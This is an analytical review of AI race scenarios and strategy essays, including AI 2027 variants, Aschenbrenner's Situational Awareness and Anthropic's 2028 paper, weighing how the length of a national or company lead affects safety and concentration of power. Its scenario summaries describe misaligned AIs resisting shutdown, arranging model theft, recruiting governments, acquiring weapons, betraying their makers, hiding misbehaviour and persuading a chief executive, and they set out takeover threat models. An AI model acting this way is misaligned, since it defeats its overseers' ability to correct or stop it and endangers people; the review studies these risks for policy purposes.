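| American company that ends up in front | OpenBrain | OpenBrain, with its rivals' compute | Elaris, with OpenBrain's compute |
| People who direct its AI | Nobody, in practice | A committee of American executives and officials | A similar committee, with some allied votes |
| China's government | Loses control to AI | Falls in a coup around 2030 | Falls in later decades |
| Government of the world | AI | Controlled by the United States | Led by the United States |
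| Resources of space | All to misaligned AI | Most to the American AI | 25% to the American AI, 50% to DeepCent's, 25% to Agent-4 |

Veld's shorter lead changes which American company wins, but the story still ends with only one leading American project. In both the slowdown ending and the one-month version, the President combines companies because the United States has lost its lead over China. A close race between American companies doesn't prevent this consolidation and may make it easier, since Elaris and NeuroMorph have already merged by the time the government steps in.

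The close race does give the United States a fallback. In the original, shelving Agent-4 sets OpenBrain back about three months. In Veld's version, officials can turn off the best model in the country and still have Elara-3. If two companies are a month apart, giving up the leader's model should set the country back about a month. Elaris has fallen further behind than that by October, so the delay is longer, but Elaris also takes over most of OpenBrain's compute. Elara-3 also helps to expose OpenBrain's model, because it can run tests that would take human researchers months to design.

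Power is slightly more dispersed at the top than in *AI 2027*. The allies with seats are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and Japan, South Korea, Germany, France and Israel. They can vote on specified major decisions, including anything that might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, while the Americans decide most other matters alone. But the allies seem to have no part in the most important decision in the story, which is how to divide space. Elara-3 negotiates the division with the other two AIs and reports the agreement to the White House, which accepts it and keeps it secret from everyone below the highest levels of the American government.

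The Chinese government doesn't know about that deal either, and DeepCent's AI betrays the government just as it does in the slowdown ending. Humans do worse overall, because three-quarters of space goes to AIs that don't share human goals. When AI Futures Project posted the story on LessWrong, a reader asked how resources would pass from the companies that own them to the AIs. Another reader answered that the AIs would control resources once they had enough military power on their side to stop anyone from taking them. On that view, the AIs' share depends more on how many weapons they can get than on how many months ahead they are.

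### What the shorter lead can explain

Veld names two main changes to *AI 2027*, the shorter lead and Agent-4's resistance to being shut down. Kokotajlo admits that the original was flawed on the second point, because its Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when its makers turn against it. Since Veld makes both changes at once, comparing the two stories can't isolate the effect of the shorter lead. Separating the two effects would take two more stories, one with a long lead and an Agent-4 that resists, and one with a short lead and an Agent-4 that gives in.

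Most of what happens after October follows from Agent-4's resistance to shutdown. Agent-4 arranges the second theft, which puts China in the lead and prompts the President to merge the companies. It also recruits the governments that the United States then tries to win back with compute and committee seats, and it obtains the weapons it uses to secure a quarter of space. If Agent-4 had accepted shutdown, the allies might never have got their votes, and humans might have kept much more of space.

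Veld also changed three smaller assumptions. Alignment is slightly easier, AI is better at persuading and manipulating people, and the American government is somewhat more competent. The last change is bigger than it may seem. In a comment on *AGI probably not 2027*, one of the original story's authors described its government as "incompetent" and "bumbling", and captured by corporate lobbyists and chief executives. A government like that might not have shut Agent-4 down on ambiguous evidence, however close the other companies were. OpenBrain kept Agent-4 running in one of the two original endings.

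The early releases, the hospital deaths and the merger of the two followers are easier to trace to the one-month lead, but they also depend on how the story portrays the companies. It makes Elaris careful, with plenty of compute, and puts the reckless company in front. If the two had swapped places, the company with the aligned AI might have had the one-month lead. One reader suggested writing a separate version for each real company that might lead, since they behave differently.

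Another reader doubted the public reaction, and thought that four deaths would be in the news for a day and that a real shift in opinion would take about 10,000 deaths. If so, the companies could release dangerous models early without anyone becoming much more cautious, and the main benefit of a close race in Veld's story would disappear.

### Three effects of a close race

Veld concludes that, in general, when several companies are close together, each is more reluctant to slow down, they release powerful models sooner to raise money, and the world gets a wider variety of powerful AIs.

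The first effect makes catastrophe more likely, because companies have a reason to move compute from safety to capabilities. Veld gave this little weight in the story, since OpenBrain already uses only 3% of its compute for alignment in *AI 2027*. NeuroMorph and Elaris devote 9% and 7%, so the two companies under the most pressure to catch up are the most careful. This could happen, but Veld generally expects the reverse. Even NeuroMorph is in a hurry, and uses its third model internally although it can't rule out that the model has just become better at hiding its misbehaviour. The story's fairly hopeful ending is therefore weak evidence that a one-month lead would be safe.

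Veld thinks the second effect probably reduces both the risk of losing control to AI and the risk of concentrated power. If people outside the companies use powerful models, they learn what AI can do and demand more scrutiny and safety work. Another possible benefit, which Veld doesn't mention, is that a company's leaders have less of an advantage over everyone else when recent models are widely available.

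The first half of the claim fits the story better than the second. The hospital deaths make the public and the government more willing to act on the Agent-4 memo, which helps get a misaligned AI switched off. But a government that takes AI more seriously may also want to run it, and Veld's government puts most of the leading companies' compute under one management. Wider use therefore shifts power from OpenBrain to the state. Accidents can also alert the public without any release. In July 2026, for example, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI security test attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. There were about a thousand of them, according to Kokotajlo.

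The AI Futures Project has since proposed spreading AI much more widely than a close race among three companies would. In *AI 2040*, its July 2026 plan for delaying superintelligence, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier without depending on leaks or hurried product launches.

Veld is unsure whether the third effect, variety, is good or bad. More companies make it more likely that one of them builds an aligned AI, but also that one builds a dangerous AI. An aligned AI can tell the truth about itself and get help from humans who believe it. A misaligned AI can break laws and act without permission, and in some areas, possibly including biological weapons, attack may be easier than defence. In the story, Agent-4 and DeepCent's model put their chance of taking over at only 10% in November, but Veld thinks they would have succeeded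 eventually if Elara-3 had taken longer to overtake them. So the outcome may depend on an aligned AI's lead over misaligned ones, whichever companies built them. Veld admits to being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, which is part of the reason Elaris succeeds.

Veld was surprised by how closely the ending resembled the original slowdown ending. Veld had tried one version without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but ran into problems with both. Consensus-1 came from *AI 2027*, so the resemblance may be due as much to borrowing as to the closeness of the race. Veld also thinks the treaty could plausibly collapse into a world war, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to work out.

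Kokotajlo likes the story but finds the upheaval and the treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he takes them seriously because similar things often happen in the project's tabletop exercises. He suggests that there might instead have been a third world war, or that the United States might have kept racing and won everything. In that case, Elaris and its committee would not have had to share space with two other AIs, and a one-month lead would have left even more power in one place.

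## Strategy essays that treat a long lead as a goal

*AI 2027* and its one-month variant take the lead as a premise. Strategy essayists treat it as something governments can lengthen, and some name a target. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of about two years. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) sets a target of 12 to 24 months. Writers close to the AI Futures Project have worked out what a careful leader could do with a lead of a year or more, with a few months' lead, or with none. They all expect extra time to make superintelligence safer, mainly because the leader could stop and repair its AI. This argument works best if the leader is trustworthy.

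### Two years or two months

In Situational Awareness, a book-length essay series published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner describes an American lead of about two years over China as healthy. With a lead of two months, he writes, the United States would have "no margin at all for safety", because fear of China would push it through takeoff at full speed.

Aschenbrenner doesn't say how long a lead must be to count as healthy, but one of his examples suggests a minimum. He thinks the leading project may need to pause for about six months in the middle of takeoff to check that its AI is safe. A lead of two years or nine months would cover that pause, but a lead of two months would not. He wants more than nine months partly because he expects new weapons and other emergencies to keep coming after superintelligence arrives, and partly because he wants the United States to be far stronger than China.

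Aschenbrenner's main illustration of that strength is the Gulf War. In 1991 a US-led coalition destroyed the Iraqi army, then the fourth largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He attributes the victory to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology such as guided weapons and better sensors. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because superintelligence might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

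The Gulf War comparison supports only the claim that a long lead could be decisive. If a century of progress takes ten years, a lead of two or three years is worth 20 or 30 years at the normal pace. One year is worth ten, and two months are worth less than two years. Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive, because in a fast takeoff those months might separate roughly human-level AI from AI that could shut down an opponent's military by hacking. The Gulf War isn't evidence for this. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them, whereas a project two months ahead might have little except better software.

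A lead is also dangerous while it is growing. Aschenbrenner admits in a footnote that countries would have a big incentive to disable a rival's data centres before the rival's lead became permanent. To prevent this, he would offer China a deal once an American victory was clear. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and stay out of China's affairs, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. He thinks an earlier treaty would almost certainly fail, because a country that secretly broke it could win within months. But China would be most tempted to attack at about the time it realised it was going to lose, so the offer would have to come early enough to prevent an attack, and China would have to believe it.

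### How his account of the race has held up

Aschenbrenner thought the American lead was real but easy to lose. China could already make 7-nanometre chips, the generation used in Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's best AI chip was only two to three times worse value for money than an equivalent from Nvidia. He expected the largest data centres to run short of electricity before chips. China had an advantage there because it had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

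He thought America's advantage was in algorithms, and that it might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. But he also thought American companies guarded their methods so badly that China could take them. He wrote that someone could explain the main ideas in a one-hour call, and that the key breakthroughs for AGI might leak within 12 to 24 months.

Chips have mattered more than Aschenbrenner expected. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even using stockpiled and smuggled memory. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, export controls on manufacturing equipment have left Huawei's chipmaker, SMIC, stuck at 7 nanometres. Individual 7-nanometre chips may be good enough, as Aschenbrenner said, but China can't make nearly enough of them.

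China also hasn't yet made the all-out push for AGI that he told Americans to prepare for. Chan (2026), a China specialist, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want AI to strengthen many industries and are not aiming for AGI. Chinese spending also looks short of an all-out push. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

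Even so, Aschenbrenner was right that China could compete. When he wrote, a Chinese model had already matched GPT-4, more than a year after OpenAI released it. By May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more. The lead seems to have shrunk in the two years when he most wanted it to grow, and China caught up this much without the chips or the national effort he thought it would need.

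His warning about espionage is harder to judge, because a successful theft might stay secret for years. But American companies say that Chinese rivals are also copying their models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Securing model weights and research secrets, his main remedy, would not prevent this, because anyone with an account can collect answers.

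### One national project

The United States could get a long lead by pooling its companies' efforts. According to *Radical Optionality*, an essay on keeping governments' options open, Aschenbrenner thinks the government will eventually have to ban private work on transformative AI and run an "AGI Manhattan Project" itself. A single chain of command would then direct all the frontier AI in the country, so no company would have a lead over the others. The national lead would be the time before anyone outside that chain of command could match its AI.

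Aschenbrenner knows how dangerous such power is, but most of his examples are dictators. He describes an army and police force of robots that obey one leader perfectly, so that no coup or popular revolt could succeed. He also writes that anyone will find it hard to resist using superintelligence to crush dissent. For the United States, he hopes to rely on the "wisdom of the Framers", meaning the constitution's checks and balances. Those checks work partly because officials and soldiers can refuse illegal orders, and an army of obedient robots would weaken that safeguard in the United States just as it would in China.

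*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), another plan for a government project, lists internal power grabs and theft of the model among the threats to guard against. It also proposes that a board limit the authority of AI systems that do research, with closer oversight as the research speeds up. Measures like these slow the project down, so a country with a two-year lead could adopt them more easily than one with a two-month lead. But leaders who wanted unchecked power would have little reason to adopt them, however long their lead.

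Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, raised a related objection soon after Aschenbrenner's essays came out. Leaders who believe that a race is existential and will be over in a few years can justify almost anything, including nationalising companies and shutting out foreign researchers. Kannegieter also pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis. The paper's technical argument, that language models couldn't reason and might not for years, looks much weaker now. The political objection holds up better, and it is stronger if superintelligence really is close, because leaders could then declare an emergency more easily.

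### Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's paper, published on 14 May 2026, describes two possible versions of 2028, by which time the company expects AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a data center". In the first, the United States has tightened its export controls and made distillation harder. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing, so China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American companies release in 2028. In the second, the United States has done little or loosened its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

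Anthropic estimates that America now leads by "at least several months", and in its second, bad scenario the lead is about the same or slightly shorter. Anthropic warns in its announcement that China could overtake America, but in the scenario itself Chinese models remain slightly less capable. The value of a few months' lead changes by 2028, because AI is far more powerful by then and China makes up for its weaker models by putting them to use faster in its economy and armed forces.

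Anthropic's own Mythos Preview shows how much a lead of a few months can matter. With early access to the model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. They could do this before hostile governments had a model as good at finding the same bugs. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

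Anthropic also argues in the paper that a lead would help safety, because companies in a close race would release models sooner and test them less, while governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It says Chinese developers are already less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about who leads, but they don't show that American companies would use a longer lead to be more careful.

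Unlike Aschenbrenner, Anthropic doesn't rule out working with China on safety before anyone has won, and it supports talks between experts now. But it thinks such talks go best when the United States has a large lead.

### Where the compute figures come from

Anthropic thinks such a long lead is possible mainly because of compute. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. According to The Wire China (2026), the same figures appear in Chris McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire very generously assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's computing power still falls relative to Nvidia's, because Nvidia is improving its chips and making more of them.

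Other estimates are similar or lower. Epoch AI thinks that with only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, Feith cited an estimate that Huawei would make 1 to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the whole United States that year. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips to China, rates Chinese hardware more highly. Its spokesperson told The Wire China that leading Chinese models already run well on domestic chips. That may be true, but it doesn't show how many chips there are, and Huawei is far behind even by Nvidia's own figures.

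Anthropic's other headline figure, that with stricter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, is less solid. Anthropic attributes it to "one study", and similar estimates range from 3 to 49. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three. Counting chips understates the American advantage, since American chips are more powerful. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, counted only computing power produced in 2026, assumed no exports or smuggling, and got a ratio of 21 to 49, depending on the number format used to measure the chips' speed. Another of its estimates for 2026, also without exports or smuggling, was 31.

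An elevenfold advantage is therefore believable, but it depends on decisions by the American government, some of which have worked against it. A January 2026 rule lets the government approve sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, which together would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make that year.

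None of these ratios measures the United States' lead in months, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it gets from compute to 12 to 24 months. So far the lead has been only several months, despite a huge difference in chip production. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese companies getting around the controls. Prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in South-East Asia, which is possible because the controls cover selling chips but not renting time on them. The House Select Committee on the CCP also found that China buys large numbers of advanced chips legally.

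Distillation is the other part of the explanation. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies have created thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. A former ByteDance researcher called distillation a shortcut that saves companies from building their own supply of training data. These statements are good evidence that distillation happens and is useful, but they don't show how many months it saves.

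If Chinese companies are close mainly because of smuggled chips and distillation, stopping both might give the United States a lead of a year or more. If they are close mainly because they are good at getting results from scarce chips, the lead might grow by much less. Anthropic replies that efficiency can't replace compute for long, since finding better algorithms takes experiments, which require chips. That is a good reason to expect the lead to grow, but the lead could as easily grow to eight months as to eighteen.

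### The critics and Anthropic's own interests

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, disputes most of the paper's assumptions in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI. He notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in early 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that the date has since moved to 2028. Ding also thinks new technologies spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change how armies worked, mostly through communications and logistics, and he expects AI to follow a similar pattern. If it does, a 12-month lead in 2028 would decide little, and strict chip controls might do more harm by pushing China to build its own supply chain.

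He is equally sceptical that China would use AI faster than the United States. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, although China has strong cloud companies. This weakens the case for the second scenario, in which fast adoption makes up for slightly worse models.

One reader replied that Ding hardly considers the possibility that AI will start improving itself quickly. Ding does discuss an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers had AI write all the code for a product. For a time they had to spend every Friday cleaning up bad work, and Ding infers that a whole economy or army would need much longer to adjust. That seems right for armies, but a lead in AI research doesn't depend on them, because a company can immediately use its newest model in its own research, before anyone outside has changed how they work.

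Ding also doubts that a large American lead would be safer. He cites a mathematical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which teams race to build AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. When each team knows only its own ability, adding teams increases the danger if ability matters little compared with cutting corners, but reduces it if ability matters a lot. This is some evidence that competition isn't always dangerous, but it concerns the number of teams, while Anthropic's claim is about the gap between two countries. More practically, Ding worries that tighter chip controls will make China less willing to cooperate on safety, especially if a future agreement relies on monitoring devices built into chips.

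Anthropic also has a financial interest in its proposals, which would weaken Chinese companies that sell cheaper models and copy its own. Yao Xu and Guo Borui make a related argument in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), a response to Amodei's June policy essay. They say that his call for compulsory testing would cost Anthropic little, since it already tests heavily, but would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers. They also think that his warnings about catastrophic risks help Anthropic win investors' confidence before a possible public offering, and that the company talks about competition with China to try to repair its relations with the Trump administration.

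These motives are plausible and give reason to check Anthropic's evidence. The Huawei figures are credible because research groups that don't sell AI models reached similar ones. The target of 12 to 24 months is harder to defend because it has no comparable support. In his essay, Amodei also asks the government for the power to block dangerous models, including Anthropic's own, which a company that only wanted to get rid of competitors would be unlikely to request.

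Analysts also disagree about whether chip controls work in the long run. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* argues that very strict bans would weaken American leadership in AI. Anthropic answers that Beijing launched its big chip programmes years before the controls and still can't make enough advanced chips. The Institute for Progress adds that selling chips to China wouldn't reduce its efforts to make its own, because the government would keep ordering companies to buy domestic chips, so American sales would add to China's compute without making it more dependent on the United States. Both replies are fairly convincing for the next few years, which is the period Anthropic cares about, but they are weaker if Ding is right that the contest will last for decades.

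### States and companies in Anthropic's scenarios

In the first scenario, a few American companies have the best models. Democracies set the rules for AI, and the United States is far enough ahead to deter aggression and push China towards cooperation. In the second, the American lead is shorter, and AI and power are spread among more countries. China hosts cheap AI for much of the developing world, and its hackers remain a serious threat. Inside China, though, the Communist Party has better tools for surveillance and repression, which may make its control of citizens nearly complete.

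Anthropic says that responsibility for AI should lie with elected governments, but its scenarios leave out how those governments would control the companies. A company 12 to 24 months ahead of China might also be well ahead of the officials who regulate it. The paper discusses at length what the Communist Party would do with such a lead, but says almost nothing about what the head of a company or an American president might do with it.

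According to Fudan University's summary of the June essay, Anthropic's Amodei says that AI companies need more separation of powers and more accountability than ordinary businesses. He also warns that governments could use AI for mass surveillance, and wants to ban fully autonomous weapons within the United States. Yao and Guo object that the ban would not protect people in other countries.

The day after that essay appeared, the American government showed how much control it already had when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. American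 Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* treats the episode as a sign that export controls now extend from chips to AI systems.

Such an order can lengthen the national lead, because Chinese companies can't distil a model they can't access. But it also cuts off allied democracies, which are supposed to share the lead in Anthropic's first scenario. If the American government can decide who uses the best models, it has a power over its allies that a chip ban on China does not give it.

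### What different leads can pay for

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both say that a long lead buys time for safety, but neither says much about how to use it. The AI Futures Project and its collaborators sort the possibilities into four plans, according to who is willing to slow down and how much time they have. Marsh describes all four in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the project. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, have since worked out the third in more detail.

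| Plan | Who slows AI down | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China, under an agreement that each can verify | A takeoff of about ten years |
| B | The US government, without a strong international agreement | A lead of at least one year |
| C | A leading company that worries about misaligned AI | A lead of 1 to 12 months |
| D | Nobody, though a handful of employees work on the risks | Whatever the lead is, the company doesn't plan to spend it |

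Plan B comes closest to what Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want. The government builds up the lead by working with willing companies and sabotaging projects that won't cooperate, such as Chinese ones. It then develops the most capable AI that humans can still control and uses the lead to have that AI do safety research. Anthropic's 12 to 24 months would be enough for this, but its present lead of several months would not.

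Plan C assumes a shorter lead, with competitors, American or foreign, overtaking the leading company within 1 to 12 months if it stops. According to *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of Greenblatt and Larsen's work, the company should keep improving its AI until the AI could take over both AI research and safety research if people could trust it, and then pause. Each month of pause is most useful at that point because the AI can do a great deal of safety work. Improving the AI further before pausing would probably help little, since humans would be too slow to check the results.

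During the pause, the company makes the AI more trustworthy, then puts it in charge of the project. The pause shouldn't use up the whole lead, because the AI will need time to build its successors carefully while rivals that care less about safety catch up. A company with a six-month lead might therefore be able to pause for only four or five months. A one-month lead would leave hardly any time to investigate a serious problem, let alone fix it.

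Greenblatt and Larsen think that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result of Plan C, even though the plan assumes a responsible leader who is willing to slow down for several months. So a lead long enough for Aschenbrenner's six-month pause may still be too short to solve the problem the pause is meant for.

They also describe a case in which American companies could slow down and lose little of their lead. If China advances mostly by taking American models and methods, an American slowdown slows China too, so American companies could agree to go no faster than China would by itself. If Chinese companies depend on distillation as much as Anthropic's paper says, a close Chinese follower is less of a reason to hurry than the paper's second scenario suggests. The American companies would still have to restrain one another, though, and a Chinese company with a good enough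 model might no longer need to copy anyone.

Marsh ranks the plans by how likely they are to avoid both an AI takeover and an AI-enabled dictatorship. Plan A comes first by a wide margin, with perhaps half of Plan B's risk or less. Plan B is better than C or D, but Marsh still calls a government-led race with China "pretty terrible". China might realise that the United States was trying to dominate it and respond with force. American leaders might also hand power to an AI they didn't fully trust, in order to win sooner.

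Marsh is unsure whether a longer lead would make an agreement with China more likely, as Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both expect. A longer lead would give China a stronger reason to want an agreement, but it would give the United States less reason to accept one. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain's leaders see no point in stopping when they are winning. A longer lead would therefore help if China were the reluctant side, but could do harm if the United States were. The AI Futures Project's staff disagree about whether export controls are good or bad, partly for this reason.

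### When the leader is the danger

A long lead gives a careful project time to fix its AI, but an ambitious project could spend that time using its AI against everybody else. Suppose a country is 24 months ahead and pauses for six. After the pause, its AI is more likely to obey its owners, and rivals are still 18 months from matching it. If the country's lead were only six months, rivals would catch up by the end of the pause.

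So using up a lead by pausing also reduces the leader's power, although not right away. The project still has the strongest AI throughout the pause, and someone inside could misuse it then. In its plan for 2040, AI Futures Project doesn't expect the winner of an unrestrained race to have much of a lead, but a tiny group would still control the only superintelligences for some months, even if the AI were aligned. Shortening the national lead from two years to six months would shorten the time in which nobody abroad could resist, but it wouldn't remove the danger of misuse, because a coup at home might take less than six months.

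A foreign rival is a poor check on a domestic coup in any case, and fear of the rival can help the plotters. Marsh argues that Plan B concentrates power because leaders in a race can claim that they must keep the best models to themselves for strategic reasons, and that openness would slow the country down. That excuse is most convincing when the rival is close. A government with a two-year lead would find it harder to explain why Congress couldn't inspect its AI, though it might also be more able to ignore Congress.

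Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China has the same weakness. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs after American power had grown too great for China to resist. By then only Americans could make their government keep the promise, so China's safety would depend on American checks and balances surviving the arrival of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner has good reasons to trust those checks more than the Communist Party, but the obedient robot armies he describes are a reason to doubt that the checks would last without new protections.

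How a country gets its lead therefore matters. Keeping chips from China can lengthen the national lead without reducing how many American companies are at the frontier or how many Americans can use their models. Merging the companies or limiting access to the models lengthens the lead by letting fewer people control or use AI. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) warns against measures that reduce competition between AI companies or reserve advanced AI for a few people, and favours narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. A government worried about its own successors, or about the head of its leading company, would have reason to prefer chip restrictions even if merging companies or limiting access gave it a few more months.

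An agreement could provide the time that a long lead would, without the superiority. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that under Plan A, the United States and China would jointly regulate AI development, so that each could take its time without fearing that the other would race ahead. *AI 2040* works out such an agreement in detail. Its open research would help expose hidden biases in the AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and no single project could build an overwhelming lead. This would protect people from a leader's misuse much better than a two-year American lead. But the agreement would need a way to catch cheating, which neither country has yet, and Marsh considers Plan A the least likely of the four.

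## Scenario sets and games that change who is ahead

A single story or essay usually assumes a lead of one size. Some researchers instead write several scenarios, or ask different groups to play through the same race. Either method could show what changes when the front-runner is further ahead, but most of these exercises vary many things at once, and few give the lead in months. They are better at showing how followers react to falling behind, which the strategy essays discuss only briefly.

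### Five futures and ten endings

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They differ mainly in how fast AI improves and whether one dominant developer or several competitors build the best systems. Each scenario has two endings. The leading American company is always called FrontierAI.

| Scenario | Gaps given | What puts the leaders ahead | Who has control at the end |
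|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | An open-weight company matches FrontierAI's breakthrough in four months | A very large training run, until rivals learn its methods | Nobody in particular |
| Big AI | Europe is 12 to 18 months behind; the top American companies are level | Chips, customers and data | Three American companies |
| Diplomacy | None | AI that speeds up research | Treaty countries and a few licensed companies, or the American and Chinese governments |
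| Arms Race | Europe is nine months behind; China draws level after a theft | A secret state project that pools three companies' work | Undecided in a war, or split among American, Chinese and European blocs |
| Take-off | Chinese developers start a few months behind, and later release a rival model after two | AI that does the research | Mostly AI systems, benign in one ending and misaligned in the other |

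In Big AI, power becomes concentrated even though no company leads the others. Three American companies end up with about 85% of the world market for advanced AI, because newcomers can't afford the chips and customers can't easily leave. In the "Silicon Blackmail" ending, the European Union tries to strengthen its data-protection rules, and the companies jointly warn that they might pull out. The EU backs down, and the companies then use the same threat against American states. So a close race protects people from the leading company only if its rivals would behave differently.

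Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, on the think tank's website, gives another version of this scenario with two endings. In one, the EU refuses to give in to the blackmail, and the American companies start to suspend their services there. In the other, a European company called NimbusAI has built a model that rivals the best American ones at most popular tasks. One American company carries out its threat to leave, but the other four stay.

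These two endings come closest to showing what a shorter lead would change. Europe can manage without an American supplier if a follower is close behind. But American policy differs too. In the blackmail ending alone, Washington tries to stop cloud providers abroad from training large open-weight models. The EU also gives in to the blackmail in one version and resists in the other, so its response seems to depend as much on the writers' choice as on the size of the gap.

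Take-off depicts a short lead between countries and a growing lead between companies within each country. By late 2027, AI has tripled the pace of research at FrontierAI and at its Chinese rival, UnboundAI, and both are pulling away from their domestic competitors. FrontierAI then releases an open-weight model that is five months out of date. The American president, worried about FrontierAI's growing power, asks it to sell access to its internal model. The chief executive resists until the model persuades him to agree. Competition from China doesn't help the president supervise FrontierAI, but it leads both companies to release more.

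In Arms Race, the President combines the work of the three leading American companies in a project that only 200 people know about. China steals several models and catches up by June 2027, but falls behind again because it has weaker infrastructure and less practical experience. By 2028 its leaders fear that superhuman AI will give the United States a permanent military advantage. In one ending they invade Taiwan, and in the other they blockade it and threaten nuclear war, and the United States agrees to pause some of its military AI. China is equally far behind in both endings, so a follower's decision can matter as much as the size of the lead.

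### Every lead under a year counts as the same

The lead did influence the choice of scenarios. According to the Centre for Future Generations, its researchers reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations. One question was whether any developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors, a lead the researchers thought could give it more time for safety work and make it easier for governments to intervene. Another was whether the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. The researchers discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and refined these into the final set.

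A one-year threshold is too coarse for most of the leads that forecasters argue about. The leads of two months and six months in *AI 2027* and one month in its later variant all fall below it, so the method can't compare them. Only Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months falls on the other side, so the method could compare the world Anthropic wants with the present one.

The researchers also ruled out combining a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead over China, unless there is an international safety agreement. This makes sense if the front-runner is American, because a company a year ahead of everyone is a year ahead of China. But if a Chinese developer were a year ahead, both conditions would hold, because the best American developer would be behind China and therefore less than a year ahead of it. The rule therefore also excludes a clear Chinese lead without such an agreement,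 and none of the five scenarios contains one.

The first drafts of Arms Race led to open conflict. Outside reviewers improved the set by suggesting that the two countries might instead settle into a long standoff, which became the other ending. Reviewers can notice a possible reaction like this without knowing how likely it is, and the researchers decided not to give probabilities. Both this project and *AI 2027* include a stolen model and misaligned AIs that agree on a joint successor. This overlap is weak evidence that either event is likely, because the 20 experts the researchers consulted included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

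### RAND's eight futures

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), describes eight futures that vary along two dimensions, one of which is centralisation. In four of them several actors race closely to build AGI, and in the other four one actor leads. Each group has a future that strengthens the United States, one that strengthens its adversaries, one that weakens both, and one in which development stops or slows sharply.

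| Future | Development | Gap given | Who ends up with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several actors | Growing, no figure | The United States and its allies |
| Cold War 2 | Several actors | Rough parity | The United States and China, each with its own AGI |
| The Wild Frontier | Several actors | None, as followers catch up easily | Nobody |
| The Corked Bottle | Several actors | None | Governments under a treaty that the United States and China evade |
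| The New '90s | One leader | More than a year | The US government |
| Authoritarian Advantage | One leader | China leads in using AI, no figure | China and other authoritarian governments |
| The AGI Coup | One leader | None | A coalition of AI systems |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One leader | A growing American lead, no figure | Undecided, with a risk of war |

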